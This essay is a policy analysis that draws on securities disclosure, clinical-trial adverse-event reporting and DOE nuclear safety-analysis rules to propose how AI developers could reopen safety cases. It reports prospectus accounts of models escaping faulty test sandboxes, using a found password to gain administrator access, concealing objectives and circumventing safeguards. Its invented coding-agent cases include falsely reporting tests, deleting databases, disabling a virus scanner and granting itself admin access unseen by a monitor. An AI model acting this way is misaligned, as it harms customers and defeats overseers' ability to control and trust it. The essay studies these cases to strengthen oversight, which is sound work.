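No court appears to have applied the materiality test to an AI safety argument, and nobody seems to have proposed this version of it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) comes closest. It argues that AI needs a second prospectus about the risks to people other than investors. That would be a new kind of disclosure, whereas the reviewer's test determines when a company has to check its own reasoning.

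Replacing the investor with a reviewer also changes how to measure harm. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose an event suggests a 0.1% chance that a company worth $1 billion will cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss to shareholders is at most $1 million, or 0.1% of the company, which few investors would notice. The expected loss to everyone is $100 million. A reviewer has to use the larger figure, so an event that investors would ignore can still be material to safety.

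The Court's reason for preferring "would" to "might" also applies less strongly to safety reviews, because shareholders have little time to read, while companies pay safety reviewers to sort through odd events. A company could sensibly use "might" to decide which events a reviewer looks at and "would" to decide which claims to reopen.

Securities law often permits silence. In *Basic*, the Court noted that a company with no duty to disclose does not mislead by staying silent, and Basic could have answered "no comment" to questions about a merger. The claim against Matrixx rested largely on what it had told investors. If an AI policy worked this way, a developer could avoid reassessment by saying as little as possible about its models. The duty to reassess should instead arise from the event, as the duty to disclose does under the cyber rule.

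Enforcement is the biggest difference. The SEC can investigate a company that hides a material fact, and investors can sue the company for damages and obtain its internal emails. The people whom an AI developer's bad judgement would hurt usually have no such powers. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance its stockholders' profits against its public mission and the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance.

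AI policies also lack case law. "Total mix" was nearly as vague as "material" in 1976, and companies learned what it meant from later court cases over merger talks and a nasal spray. AI developers mostly make such decisions in private, so they can't learn from one another's difficult decisions. They could start by publishing short explanations of how they handled real incidents, including those that led to no change. These would carry less weight than a judge's explanations, since developers will tend to judge their own conduct leniently, but outsiders could see whether the standard was becoming looser.

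### What Anthropic told investors about its models

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market. Its prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", along with more ordinary risks such as lawsuits and competition. These warnings have a legal weight that a blog post about safety lacks. The State of AI points out that a company can be held liable for them, because it makes them to people deciding whether to buy its shares. However, the cover of the prospectus states that the SEC does not vouch for their accuracy.

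Some companies describe a danger as hypothetical after it has already happened. Matrixx, for example, warned in a quarterly report that it might face product-liability claims but didn't mention that two users had already sued. Anthropic's SEC filing avoids this by covering actual incidents as well as possible ones. In a passage that ABC News quotes in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

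Anthropic also described the cybersecurity tests in which its models reached real computers because of a faulty setup. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports these details from the prospectus:

- Four models accessed outside systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours.
- One found a stored password, used it to gain administrator privileges, changed settings and looked at a person's private data.
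- Anthropic found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight or coordinating with each other.
- The company suspended some cybersecurity tests and temporarily halted the riskier reinforcement-learning environments.

An investor learns from this what happened and what it might cost. A safety reviewer would also want to know what the incidents showed about the models. Anthropic investigated this separately and found two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would take harmful actions to complete a task. Both findings fit the statement that no model was trying to escape, but they bear much more directly on claims about how the models behave.

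In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This would matter to any reviewer because it is an undercutting defeater for every claim that rests on those measurements. But investors can respond only by paying less for the shares, since they have no power to reopen a safety case.

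Critics disagree about how frank the filing is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger considerably and treated alignment problems as routine in order to sound like a normal company. Both could be right, since a filing can be extreme for a prospectus and still mild compared with what Anthropic believes. Few shareholders will read 69,800 words of risks, and the Court in *TSC* was trying to prevent companies from overwhelming shareholders with that much information.

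Once Anthropic's shares are trading, the cyber rule will apply to it too, but probably won't cover incidents like these. The rule covers attacks that endanger a company's own systems or the information on them. If a model breaks into someone else's server, the model's developer would probably have no duty to file under Item 1.05, though the server's owner might have to report the attack if it is a listed company and the damage is material to its own investors.

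## Drug safety: expected and unexpected adverse events

Under a materiality standard, someone has to judge how important an event is after it happens. A company running a clinical trial makes part of that judgement in advance. It keeps a dated list, which regulators call the reference safety information, of the serious reactions it already expects from the drug. This list sets a very clear novelty threshold for reporting. If a patient has a serious reaction that isn't on the list, and the drug may have caused it, the company has to report the case to regulators within days. If the reaction is on the list, the company normally just records it.

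The rules come from E2A, a guideline endorsed in 1994 by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The FDA, the US drug regulator, published it as *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995).

### From a sick patient to a report

Suppose a company is testing a new arthritis drug, and its list includes hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver. (The company and the drug are invented.) On 1 June a hospital tells the company that a patient in the trial has fulminant hepatitis, in which the liver suddenly fails. The company's staff work through these questions:

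1. Is the event serious? Under E2A, an event is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or keeps them there longer, disables them, or causes a birth defect. This one threatens the patient's life.
2. Is there a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it? The patient's doctor finds no virus or other likely cause, so there is.
3. Is it unexpected? The list mentions hepatitis but not this far more severe form, so it is.

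The answer to all three questions is yes, so the company must send regulators an expedited report. Because the reaction was life-threatening, the company must notify them within 7 days, by 8 June, and send a fuller report within another 8 days, by 16 June. For a serious reaction that wasn't life-threatening, it would have 15 days to report.

A severe adverse event is not necessarily a "serious" one. A severe headache, for example, usually isn't serious, because it rarely puts anyone in hospital. A reaction also doesn't count as life-threatening just because a worse version of it could have killed the patient. But an event usually does count as serious if doctors had to step in to prevent a death or a hospital stay, so the definition covers some near misses.

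The company has an interest in answering no to the second question. Under the European Commission's *Clinical Trials Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 Questions & Answers* (2025), the trial doctor usually answers it, and the company can't overrule a doctor who suspects the drug. It can only record its disagreement in the report.

A company could also gain time by being slow to read its messages. *Clinical trials for medicines*, UK guidance for rules that came into force on 28 April 2026, prevents this by counting the time from when the information reaches the company, even if nobody there has read it. The US rule, reproduced in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, is looser. Its 7 days for fatal and life-threatening reactions run from when the company first receives the information, but its 15 days run from when the company determines that a case qualifies. The SEC's deadline for reporting cyberattacks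 has the same weakness, because it also runs from the company's own determination.

### More specific or more severe than the list

A reaction can be unexpected even if the list contains something like it. The first two examples below come from E2A, and the European Commission added the others:

| On the list | New case | Why it is unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney failure | Interstitial nephritis, an inflammation inside the kidney | More specific |
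| Hepatitis | Fulminant hepatitis | More severe |
| Stroke | Stroke caused by a clot that travelled to the brain | More specific |
| Brief rise in liver test results | Rise that lasts several months | More severe |

A diagnosis of interstitial nephritis is worth reporting even if the company already expected kidney failure, which it can cause, because the more specific diagnosis is a clue to how the drug does its damage. Interstitial nephritis is often an allergic reaction, so a company that had been trying to protect patients' kidneys by lowering the dose might need to do something else.

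Under the EU and UK guidance, a reaction is also unexpected if it happens more often than the list states. Under E2A and the US rule, a higher frequency is a separate reason to inform regulators.

### What may go on the list

The European Commission restricts which reactions a company can list as expected, because companies could otherwise avoid reporting reactions by listing them. The company should normally have seen the reaction more than once and have reasonable evidence that the drug caused it. It can't list a reaction just because similar drugs cause it or the drug's chemistry makes it likely. For instance, a drug that weakens the immune system will probably lead to infections, but the company can list only the particular infections that patients have had, such as pneumonia. Entries must use terms from a standard medical dictionary, and "infections" is too broad to be accepted. Early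 in a drug's development the list may be empty, and then every serious reaction that the drug may have caused is unexpected.

Until regulators approve a drug for sale, its list of expected reactions can't include fatal ones. The company therefore has to report every death that the drug may have caused, even the tenth from the same cause, unless regulators agreed beforehand to treat certain deaths as results of the disease. After approval, a fatal reaction is expected only if the official product information clearly states that the drug can cause it. A reaction's severity can therefore require a report even when the reaction isn't new, which stops a company from treating repeated deaths as routine.

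### When one case is enough

A single case can implicate a drug if the same event is rare among people who aren't taking it. Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction, is rare, and drugs are a well-known cause, so under the US rule one case is enough for a report. Drugs don't commonly cause torn tendons, but few patients would tear one without the drug, so one or a few cases can be enough.

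In a trial of older people, however, a doctor examining a patient who had a heart attack can't tell whether the drug caused it, because the patient might have had one anyway. Suppose 1,000 patients take the drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and there are 25 heart attacks in the first group and 10 in the second. Only an aggregate analysis, which compares the groups, can show the link. The US rule therefore tells companies not to report such events individually, but to report them if the analysis finds more of them among patients on the drug.

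### Expected reactions that become more common

Reactions already on the list also need aggregate analysis. In the European Commission's sample list, 9 of 328 patients (2.7%) had an intestinal perforation, a hole in the gut. Suppose 20 of 400 patients (5%) have one in a new trial. Each case matches the list, so an employee who checks them one at a time will file all 20 without sending a report. Someone has to count them to see that the rate has nearly doubled.

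If the true rate were 2.7%, the chance of seeing 20 or more cases would be less than 1%. But the 2.7% is an estimate from nine cases, and after allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate, luck would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The US rule requires companies to report a "clinically important" increase, even if it is not statistically significant. A company that dismissed the doubling because it might be luck would be repeating Matrixx's argument about Zicam.

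This comparison needs a stated frequency, so the UK guidance rejects "not known" as an entry. But regulators prefer broad categories, and "common" covers 1% to 10%. A list that used only "common" would still match after the rate had nearly doubled, so actual counts are more useful.

E2A has changed little in thirty years, and EMA's *ICH E2A Clinical safety data management*, a page from the European Medicines Agency, still gives it as the current version. Recent revisions have mostly left the basic test alone:

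- In September 2025 ICH adopted a revised guideline for drugs already on sale, ICH's *Post-Approval Safety Data* (2025).
- In December 2025 FDA (2025) issued final guidance for companies running trials. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances*, the changes from the 2021 draft include new recommendations on aggregate analysis.
- In March 2026 the European Commission released version 7.2 of its guidance. The additions that EMWA (2026), an association of medical writers, lists concern trial results, serious breaches and inspection reports.

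DIA Global Forum's *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* points out that E2A already called for reports on expected reactions that become more frequent, so this part of FDA's approach is not new.

### Listing a reaction stops the reports

Once a reaction is on the list, the company no longer has to report each case. The list exists for this purpose, but it also gives companies a reason to add reactions they no longer want to report. Regulators limit this by controlling when a new version of the list takes effect.

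Suppose the arthritis company wants to add pancreatitis to its list. It finishes version 6 on 1 September, and the regulator approves it on 20 November. If a patient gets pancreatitis on 10 October, the company has to use version 5 and report the case as unexpected. It can't downgrade the report after the approval. The UK guidance also expects the company to keep the new terms out of its safety database until the regulator approves them, because the software would otherwise sort cases by an unapproved list.

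Regulators recommend updating the list of expected reactions once a year, with the annual safety report. The UK guidance describes a company that adds several reactions mid-year. In its annual report, the company must still judge the year's cases by the list that applied at the start of the year, so cases the new list had exempted reappear as unexpected. The regulator then asks the company to justify the change.

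The best safeguard is that when a company adds a reaction to the list of expected ones, it has to update its statement of the drug's benefits and risks and decide whether existing precautions are enough. MHRA Inspectorate's *Reference Safety Information (RSI) for Clinical Trials Part III* (2021), a blog post by UK inspectors, describes further precautions such as extra monitoring or changing who can join the trial. In safety-case terms, a company can treat a reaction as expected only after it has reopened the claims that the reaction affects.

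Outside approval has drawbacks. The European drug industry's association, EFPIA (2016), complained that regulators were rejecting more applications because of the lists and judging the same list inconsistently.

Even a well-controlled list of expected reactions leaves out the safeguards around the drug. Suppose the arthritis trial relies on weekly blood tests to catch hepatitis before anyone needs hospital care. A patient has a normal test on Monday and goes into hospital with ordinary hepatitis on Wednesday. Hepatitis is on the list, so the case counts as expected and needs no expedited report. But it is a good reason to doubt the blood tests, which every patient in the trial depends on. The US rule requires companies to review all safety information promptly, so someone should notice the problem, but it sets no fixed number of days for that review.

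### How well the filter works

FDA officials led by Jonathan Jarow and Sean Khozin audited a random sample of 160 expedited reports from 2015 for *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*. According to Mezher (2016), *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, 86% of the reports were uninformative or did not meet FDA's criteria, and 54% were about events already on the list. Only 38 reports were about serious, unexpected events possibly caused by the drug. Of those, 16 described events that the officials would have anticipated among such patients anyway, which leaves 22 useful reports.

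The FDA's cancer office alone received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year between 2006 and 2014, or about 48 a day. If the sample is typical, about 7 of those 48 were worth reading.

Most of the problem came from how companies applied the three questions, rather than from the list itself. If they had applied the questions correctly, they would have sent 38 reports instead of 160, and more than half of the 38 would have been useful. FDA had rewritten its rule in 2010 to achieve this, but the number of reports rose slightly. The officials blamed differences between countries' rules, companies' worries about liability, and unclear thresholds for aggregate reporting. Under the US rule, a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm, but this evidently hasn't reassured companies enough. They still have reason to send unnecessary reports, which mostly waste the regulator's time,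 because a missing report can get them into serious trouble.

The audit covered only reports that companies had sent, so it can't show how many they should have sent but didn't. Inspectors are better placed to find those. *Reference Safety Information for the Stakeholder Engagement Meeting March 2016* (2016), a set of slides from the UK regulator, reports that most inspections at the time led to major or critical findings on this subject, at both companies and non-commercial organisations. The slides suggest that companies were misusing the list both to send unnecessary reports and to leave out required ones, though they don't give a rate of missed reactions.

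### A system card as a reference list

When an AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing how the model did in tests and what problems the developer found. The system card is the closest thing AI has to a reference list. Suppose the card for a coding agent, invented for this example, includes these statements:

- The agent sometimes says it has run tests when it hasn't.
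- The agent occasionally deletes files it wasn't asked to delete.
- The agent can be overeager in completing tasks.

Three customers then report incidents:

| Event | Closest statement | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tells a pharmacy chain that it has tested a change to the chain's software. It hasn't, and the chain can't fill prescriptions for a day. | Says it has run tests | Expected |
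| The agent deletes a retailer's order database and both backups. | Deletes files | Unexpected, because it is more severe |
| The agent turns off a law firm's virus scanner, which was slowing it down. An administrator notices and turns it back on. | Overeager | Unexpected, because it is more specific |

All three are serious under the drug definition, which covers cases where someone had to step in. In each case the logs show what the agent did, so one case is enough to establish the cause. Developers have an advantage over doctors here because they can often read a step-by-step record of the agent's actions. They would still need aggregate analysis for some questions. For example, if customers' software seemed to have more security flaws since they started using the agent, one flaw would be weak evidence that the agent was responsible, because programmers made such mistakes before they had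 it. The developer would have to compare similar projects with and without the agent.

The developer could dispute two of these classifications by arguing that a database is made of files and that "overeager" includes turning off a virus scanner. Drug regulators avoid most such arguments by requiring terms from a shared dictionary. AI developers have no equivalent, and even more events would count as expected under a word like "overeager" than under "infections", since "overeager" covers almost anything an agent might do to finish its work.

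The pharmacy incident is more worrying, because the developer could call it expected and do nothing more. Suppose the safety case assumes that customers test the agent's changes before using them. The pharmacy chain relied on the agent's word instead of testing, so the assumption is false, and the developer should reopen every claim that depends on it. A novelty threshold misses this incident for the same reason it missed the failed blood tests in the arthritis trial.

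### What an AI list would need

The statement about tests gives no frequency and no limit on how bad the consequences can be. Here is how it might look as a proper entry:

| Part | System card | Reference list |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Says it has run tests when it hasn't | Says it has run a software test when it hasn't |
| Frequency | "Sometimes" | 3 in 100,000 coding sessions (60 cases in 2 million) |
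| Worst outcome covered | None stated | A programmer loses a day's work |
| Where it applies | The model | This version of the model, in the coding product |
| In force from | Publication | Approval by a reviewer outside the product team |

With this entry, the pharmacy incident counts as unexpected because it did far more harm than the entry covers. The developer would also notice if next month's 2 million sessions produced 150 of the cases the entry covers instead of 60.

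The percentages in real system cards usually come from tests, often ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. If an agent lies about testing in 4% of runs designed to tempt it, that rate doesn't show whether 150 cases among ordinary customers is high. The developer has to count cases in real use. This is easier for it than for a drug company because it knows how many sessions there were. But it will count only the cases that its monitoring or its customers notice. If the monitoring improves, the frequency will appear to rise, so the entry should also state how the developer found the cases.

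The list should not pass automatically from one model to the next. Biosimilars are near-copies of biological drugs. Under the UK guidance, until the company has proved that the copy is similar to the original, every serious reaction the copy may have caused counts as unexpected, even if the original is known to cause it. A new version of a model may differ from its predecessor more than a biosimilar differs from the original, so the developer should start with an empty list or show that the old entries still apply. For the same reason, a behaviour shouldn't count as expected just because other companies' models show it too.

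Some outcomes should never be listed as expected, just as deaths aren't for unapproved drugs. A developer could apply this rule only to deaths and to cases where an agent disables the systems monitoring it. Each such event would then need a review, however many had come before.

Outside approval is harder to copy, because developers can change a system card without asking anyone. A reviewer from another part of the company is a weak substitute for a regulator. A developer could still require that someone reassess the risk before an addition to the card takes effect, and that earlier events keep their original classification.

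Using the system card itself as the list would also give developers a reason to add long, vague descriptions of everything that might go wrong, because every fault on the card would become "expected". At present, a developer gets no exemption for describing its model's faults frankly. Drug companies describe everything they know about a drug's safety in the brochure for trial doctors, and the reference list is a short, separate section used only to decide which cases to report. An AI developer could likewise keep the system card as full as possible and the list of expected behaviours as short as the evidence allows.

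## Nuclear facilities: declaring that the safety analysis may be inadequate

In the arthritis trial, hepatitis was already on the list, so the reporting rule gave nobody a reason to ask whether the weekly blood tests still worked. Contractors that run nuclear facilities for the US Department of Energy (DOE), such as weapons plants and plutonium laboratories, have a rule for that kind of doubt. Each facility has a documented safety analysis, DOE's version of a safety case. A contractor that learns the analysis may be wrong or incomplete must declare a "potential inadequacy of the safety analysis", even if nothing has gone wrong and before it knows whether the analysis is at fault.

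The duty comes from section 830.203 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Unreviewed safety question process*. The contractor must make the facility safe, notify DOE, work out whether the problem needs DOE's approval, and send DOE a safety evaluation before lifting any restrictions. The deadlines in days come from DOE's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022), not from the rule. The guide isn't binding, but each contractor must follow its own procedure, which DOE has to approve.

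### What leads to a declaration

Declarations usually have one of three sources:

- **The facility doesn't match its documents.** The guide's example is an analysis that describes three pumps in a building that has two.
- **The analysis contains an error, or new information casts doubt on it.** In 2017 the contractor at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina realised that its calculations might leave out some of the reactions that produce hydrogen, an explosive gas. According to Sautman and McCabe (2017), in *Savannah River Site Resident Inspector Report for Week Ending March 3, 2017*, it banned some activities and required an engineer to check others first.
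- **Something happens.** Savannah River also made a declaration after a lid came off a can of spent nuclear fuel, as Weapons Complex Monitor reported in *SRS Declares Potential Safety Inadequacy at Spent Fuel Storage Facility* (2017).

A breakdown doesn't require a declaration if the safety analysis already allows for it. For example, the contractor just repairs a pump that fails in an expected way, but should make a declaration if corrosion that nobody had considered leaves the pump unable to do its safety job.

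Two events at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, show how this differs from a severity threshold. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency that advises DOE on safety, has inspectors at the plant and described both events in one weekly report (DNFSB, 2026). In the first, the fire department responded to a burning smell in a nuclear facility and found that a light switch had failed. The safety analysis doesn't rely on the lights, so the staff only had to order a repair. In the second, engineers found that the analysis was wrong about how a weapon in one configuration would respond to an accident. There was no smoke or damage, but the contractor declared that the analysis might be inadequate, and the error turned out to need DOE's attention.

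### The steps and their time limits

| Step | What the contractor does | Time limit in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Checks that the concern is credible | 7 days |
| Make safe | Declares the potential inadequacy and restricts work as necessary | Immediately after confirming |
| Notify | Tells DOE about the problem and the restrictions | Promptly |
| Determine | Answers six questions to find out whether DOE must approve the solution | 7 days from the declaration |
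| Evaluate | Sends DOE a safety evaluation | 30 days if DOE must approve, and always before lifting restrictions |
| Continue under restrictions | Asks DOE for temporary permission if the solution will take longer | Permission lasts 12 months at most |

During the first week, the contractor only has to find out whether the analysis *may* be inadequate. The guide warns against delaying the declaration to work out how serious the problem is. An unverified rumour isn't enough, but *PISA Process* (2010), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, tells staff that "you don't have to prove a problem". The guide also states that a contractor might be criticised for failing to consider a declaration properly, but not for considering one.

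The contractor chooses the restrictions, and DOE can order others. If the sprinklers are in doubt, the contractor might post people to watch for fires. It might stop work in one room, or carry on as normal if it can show that the equipment still does its job.

The 30-day limit doesn't apply if the contractor has put the facility into a mode where the problem poses no hazard. The 12-month limit stops temporary arrangements from becoming permanent, if DOE enforces it. In 2020, a federal office refused to extend two temporary safety documents for old problems at a waste site in Los Alamos. The contractor then had to make two new declarations, according to Plaue and Gutowski (2021) in *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending January 8, 2021*.

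### The unreviewed safety question test

The determination settles who may decide what happens next. Contractors can change their facilities without asking DOE, unless the change raises an "unreviewed safety question", roughly a risk that DOE didn't consider when it approved the analysis. The contractor's staff ask whether the change could:

1. make an accident in the safety analysis more likely
2. make the consequences of such an accident worse
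3. make safety equipment more likely to malfunction
4. make the consequences of a malfunction worse
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a new type of malfunction

After a declaration, the contractor answers these questions as if the facility's actual condition were a proposed change. If the analysis describes three pumps but the building has two, the contractor evaluates the difference as it would a plan to remove a pump. If any answer is "yes", DOE must approve the solution. If every answer is "no", the contractor could have removed the pump without permission, so it can resolve the matter itself.

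The answer to any of the first four questions is "yes" only if there is a discernible increase. Most safety analyses sort accidents into broad bands such as "unlikely" and "extremely unlikely", and moving to a higher band counts as a discernible increase. An obvious increase within a band also counts, for example if a safety switch will have to work in harsher conditions than its maker designed it for.

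A "yes" to any of the six questions doesn't mean the facility is unsafe, and a change can be safe and still need approval. Keeping the two judgments separate is useful because staff can answer the questions within a week, while a full safety evaluation may take months.

### Plutonium-238 at Los Alamos

The Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory makes power sources for spacecraft from plutonium-238. Its safety analysis estimates the radiation dose people would receive if an accident released the material as a powder. The dose depends partly on how quickly plutonium passes from the lungs into the blood. The analysis assumed slow absorption for some powders, but if absorption is moderate, the dose is 2.875 times as high.

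Plaue and Gutowski (2018) set out the reasons for doubt in *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending July 20, 2018*. Several studies of people and dogs suggested moderate absorption. The laboratory's own specialists had also examined 160 workers who had taken plutonium-238 into their bodies, and moderate or faster absorption best fitted about half of the cases. This evidence, which no new accident had prompted, was an undermining defeater. It meant that an assumption behind the dose estimates was probably false for some of the material.

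The dates below come from the DNFSB's *Safety Basis for the Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2019) and *Complex-Wide Implementation of the Potential Inadequacy of the Safety Analysis Process* (2020).

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2018 | The Board's staff discuss the problem with the laboratory | |
| 18 July 2018 | The laboratory starts its formal check of the concern | 37 |
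| 15 August 2018 | It makes a declaration and pauses work | 28 |
| 30 August 2018 | It determines that DOE must approve the solution | 15 |
| 14 December 2018 | It submits its safety evaluation | 106 |
| 1 March 2019 | The federal field office approves the evaluation | 77 |

The guide now allows 7 days for the check, 7 for the determination and 30 for the evaluation. The older version in force at the time specified "hours to days but not weeks" for the first two and a month for the third, so the laboratory was slow by that standard too. But the worst delay came before the formal process began. The Board's staff had first sent questions about the assumption in September 2017, eleven months before the declaration, and the laboratory kept using the lower dose throughout that time.

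The restrictions were well designed. The facility limits how much radioactive material can be at risk in an accident. In September 2018, managers ordered staff to multiply the amount of certain plutonium-238 compounds by 2.875 when checking it against the limit, as Plaue and Gutowski (2018) describe in *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending September 7, 2018*. A limit that had allowed 100 grams of such a compound now allowed about 35. By acting as though the doubtful assumption were false, the laboratory could safely continue some work while it looked for the answer.

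The laboratory's answer is disputed. It kept the slow-absorption assumption for powder heated above 800°C for at least two hours, and adopted an intermediate value for certain other forms. It relied on a study of dogs, from which it concluded that half the plutonium leaves the lungs in 400 days. DNFSB's staff got 134 days from the same data, which fits moderate absorption. They found no record of how the laboratory had reached its figure, and no sign that radiation health specialists had formally reviewed the evaluation. A contractor can therefore complete every step and still defend a false assumption if nobody with the right expertise checks the result.

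### A declaration without restrictions

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium in containers with a neutron-absorbing filling that helps prevent a chain reaction. In 2021 the contractor found that one of its calculations had underestimated how much water the filling could lose. In August it decided that the error didn't require a declaration. The federal office at the site then discussed that conclusion with the contractor, which reversed it about a month later (Duncan and Weathers, *Oak Ridge Activity Report for Week Ending October 8, 2021*).

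The contractor had to redo some calculations but imposed no restrictions, because some of these containers had lost very little weight since 2010. Reversing the first decision took some engineers' time, but if it had stood, the plant would have kept relying on a calculation known to be wrong.

### How often contractors make declarations

DNFSB's 2020 report gives figures for four sites, covering roughly two to three years at each between 2016 and 2020:

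| Site | Concerns examined per year | Declarations per year | Average days to check a concern | Average days for the determination | Average days for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 27 | 7 | 14 | 13 | 36 |
| Pantex | 49 | 27 | 7 | 8 | 42 |
| Savannah River | 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 49 |
| Y-12 | 26 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 33 |

Together the four sites made almost one declaration a week, so declarations are fairly ordinary. Some cases took much longer than average. Y-12 once took 109 days to make a declaration, and Savannah River once took 330 days to submit an evaluation.

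The share of concerns that led to a declaration ranged from a quarter at Los Alamos to about three quarters at Savannah River. The difference probably depends more on when each site starts counting a concern than on how good its safety analyses are. Savannah River had no formal process for checking new information, and it measured time only from when someone signed a form. One of its declarations officially took zero days, although the contractor had discovered the problem about nine days earlier.

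### Slow and avoided declarations

Contractors have delayed the start of the clock in several ways. Some held informal discussions before entering the formal process, as Los Alamos did for 37 days in the plutonium-238 case. Pantex generally waited for formal notice from the laboratories that design the weapons, even when its staff already knew about a concern. At Y-12, the contractor had seven days to decide whether information was "mature" enough to judge. If it couldn't decide, the information could stay "non-mature" indefinitely, and some potential problems stayed that way for months.

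DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-01* (2019) criticised another practice at Pantex. When staff found that the plant didn't match its safety documents, they had three days to correct the mismatch without stopping work, telling DOE or starting the process. DOE has since reported that the Board closed this recommendation.

The deadlines that sites set for themselves had little to do with how dangerous the sites were. The shortest, three business days, was at an underground waste repository whose accidents would do much less harm to the public than those at Pantex or Los Alamos. The repository's contractor said it chose the deadline to avoid disrupting waste shipments. The 2022 guide's seven-day limit should make deadlines more consistent across sites, but it won't help much if contractors can still choose when the seven days begin. UK drug regulators avoid this problem by counting from when the company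 receives the information.

A contractor can also use the check to answer the wrong question. The Los Alamos analysis estimated that a fire after an earthquake would expose a member of the public to 24.2 rem, just below DOE's guideline of 25 rem. DNFSB's staff pointed out that the estimate left out heavy equipment falling on spilled plutonium powder and throwing more of it into the air. Including this raised the estimated dose to 77 rem, or to 32 rem with a new, lower limit on the amount of material.

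The laboratory examined the concern and decided not to make a declaration. It argued that no large part of the building or its equipment could fall on all of the powder, and that the staff's figure was based on experiments with a more free-flowing powder and a different kind of floor. These arguments about the size of the effect are reasonable, but they belong in the evaluation that follows a declaration. The margin was only 0.8 rem, so a credible effect that the analysis had left out was enough to show that the analysis *might* be inadequate.

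### The same process for an AI agent

In the invented near miss at the freight company, an AI agent gave itself an administrator account and the developer's monitor did not detect it. Suppose the technician who found the account on 21 April reported it to the developer that day. Under DOE's limits, the developer would have until 28 April to declare that its safety analysis may be inadequate. It would then immediately stop the agent from changing accounts or logs without a person's approval at every customer, not just the freight company.

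The developer would have to answer the six questions by 5 May. It would answer "yes" to the third, because the monitor is safety equipment and is more likely to fail than the safety case assumed. The evaluation would be due by 4 June, and the restriction would stay until the developer had submitted the evaluation and someone else had approved it. The AI developers' own frameworks and the European Code set none of these dates.

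Copying the process would require three things that DOE's contractors already have.

For a deployed model, the equivalent of a written, approved safety basis would be a dated safety case for the whole product, including the monitor, the tools the model can use and the customers it serves. Someone outside the product team would have to approve it. Developers change prompts, tools and filters far more often than contractors rebuild laboratories, so the safety case would soon be out of date unless staff checked each change against it. The six questions could also help sort the changes a product team can make alone from those that need approval.

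DOE's exemption for new methods of analysis would be risky to copy for AI. Under the guide, a new method doesn't by itself call for a declaration, although a contractor must act if using it shows that the old analysis may be inadequate. Methods for testing AI are so immature that a better test should normally prompt a check. If a new set of tests raises many doubts at once, the developer could follow DOE's approach to large batches of concerns by agreeing on a schedule with the regulator and acting immediately on any imminent danger.

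In both the plutonium-238 and the Y-12 cases, the contractor made its declaration only after outsiders who had read the analysis challenged it. The closest equivalent to a nuclear regulator in AI is the EU's AI Office, which receives Model Reports, but a developer doesn't need its permission to lift a restriction. Until a public body has the power to require that permission, a senior official outside the product team could approve the evaluations and send copies to a government institute, though this would be a weaker check.

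A developer should also send the regulator a list of the concerns it dismissed. DOE's contractors must provide a yearly summary of their determinations, including those where every answer was "no". But a concern that never led to a declaration, such as the one about falling equipment, gets no determination, so contractors can leave it out.

Regulators can also lose their ability to check. In May 2026 the federal office that oversees Los Alamos had about 75% of its planned staff and expected to lose several more people, many of them in safety oversight, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). By July the Board had one member instead of five. It told Congress that its problems getting access to information from DOE were "the most significant in its history", in a letter quoted in an article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group. It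 has since stopped publishing many of its regular reports (Exchange Monitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*).

**A known safe state.** A nuclear contractor can usually stop handling material and leave it secured, and its safety documents define safer operating modes in advance. An AI model has no single equivalent. Switching it off may harm people who depend on it, and an agent that stops halfway through a repair can leave a customer's network down. The right restriction depends on which claim is in doubt:

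| Claim in doubt | Possible restriction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches the agent if it gives itself more access. | A person approves every change to accounts and logs. | Slower repairs |
| The agent cannot reach machines outside its sandbox. | The developer disconnects the sandbox from all networks. | The agent can't do tasks that need a connection. |
| The model cannot help a novice write ransomware. | An older model, with a safety case that still holds, answers requests about security. | Worse answers for security professionals |
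| Any claim about a model that people have already downloaded | None that the developer can enforce | The risk remains. |

Each restriction is set as if the doubtful claim were false, as when Los Alamos multiplied its plutonium quantities by 2.875. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 when it paused training of models under development, but pausing training doesn't protect users of a model already on sale.

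Developers should write the restriction next to each claim before release and test that it works. Otherwise they will have to devise one while customers complain, and the easiest option will be to decide that the concern isn't mature yet.

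## Aviation: unsafe conditions and numerical risk limits

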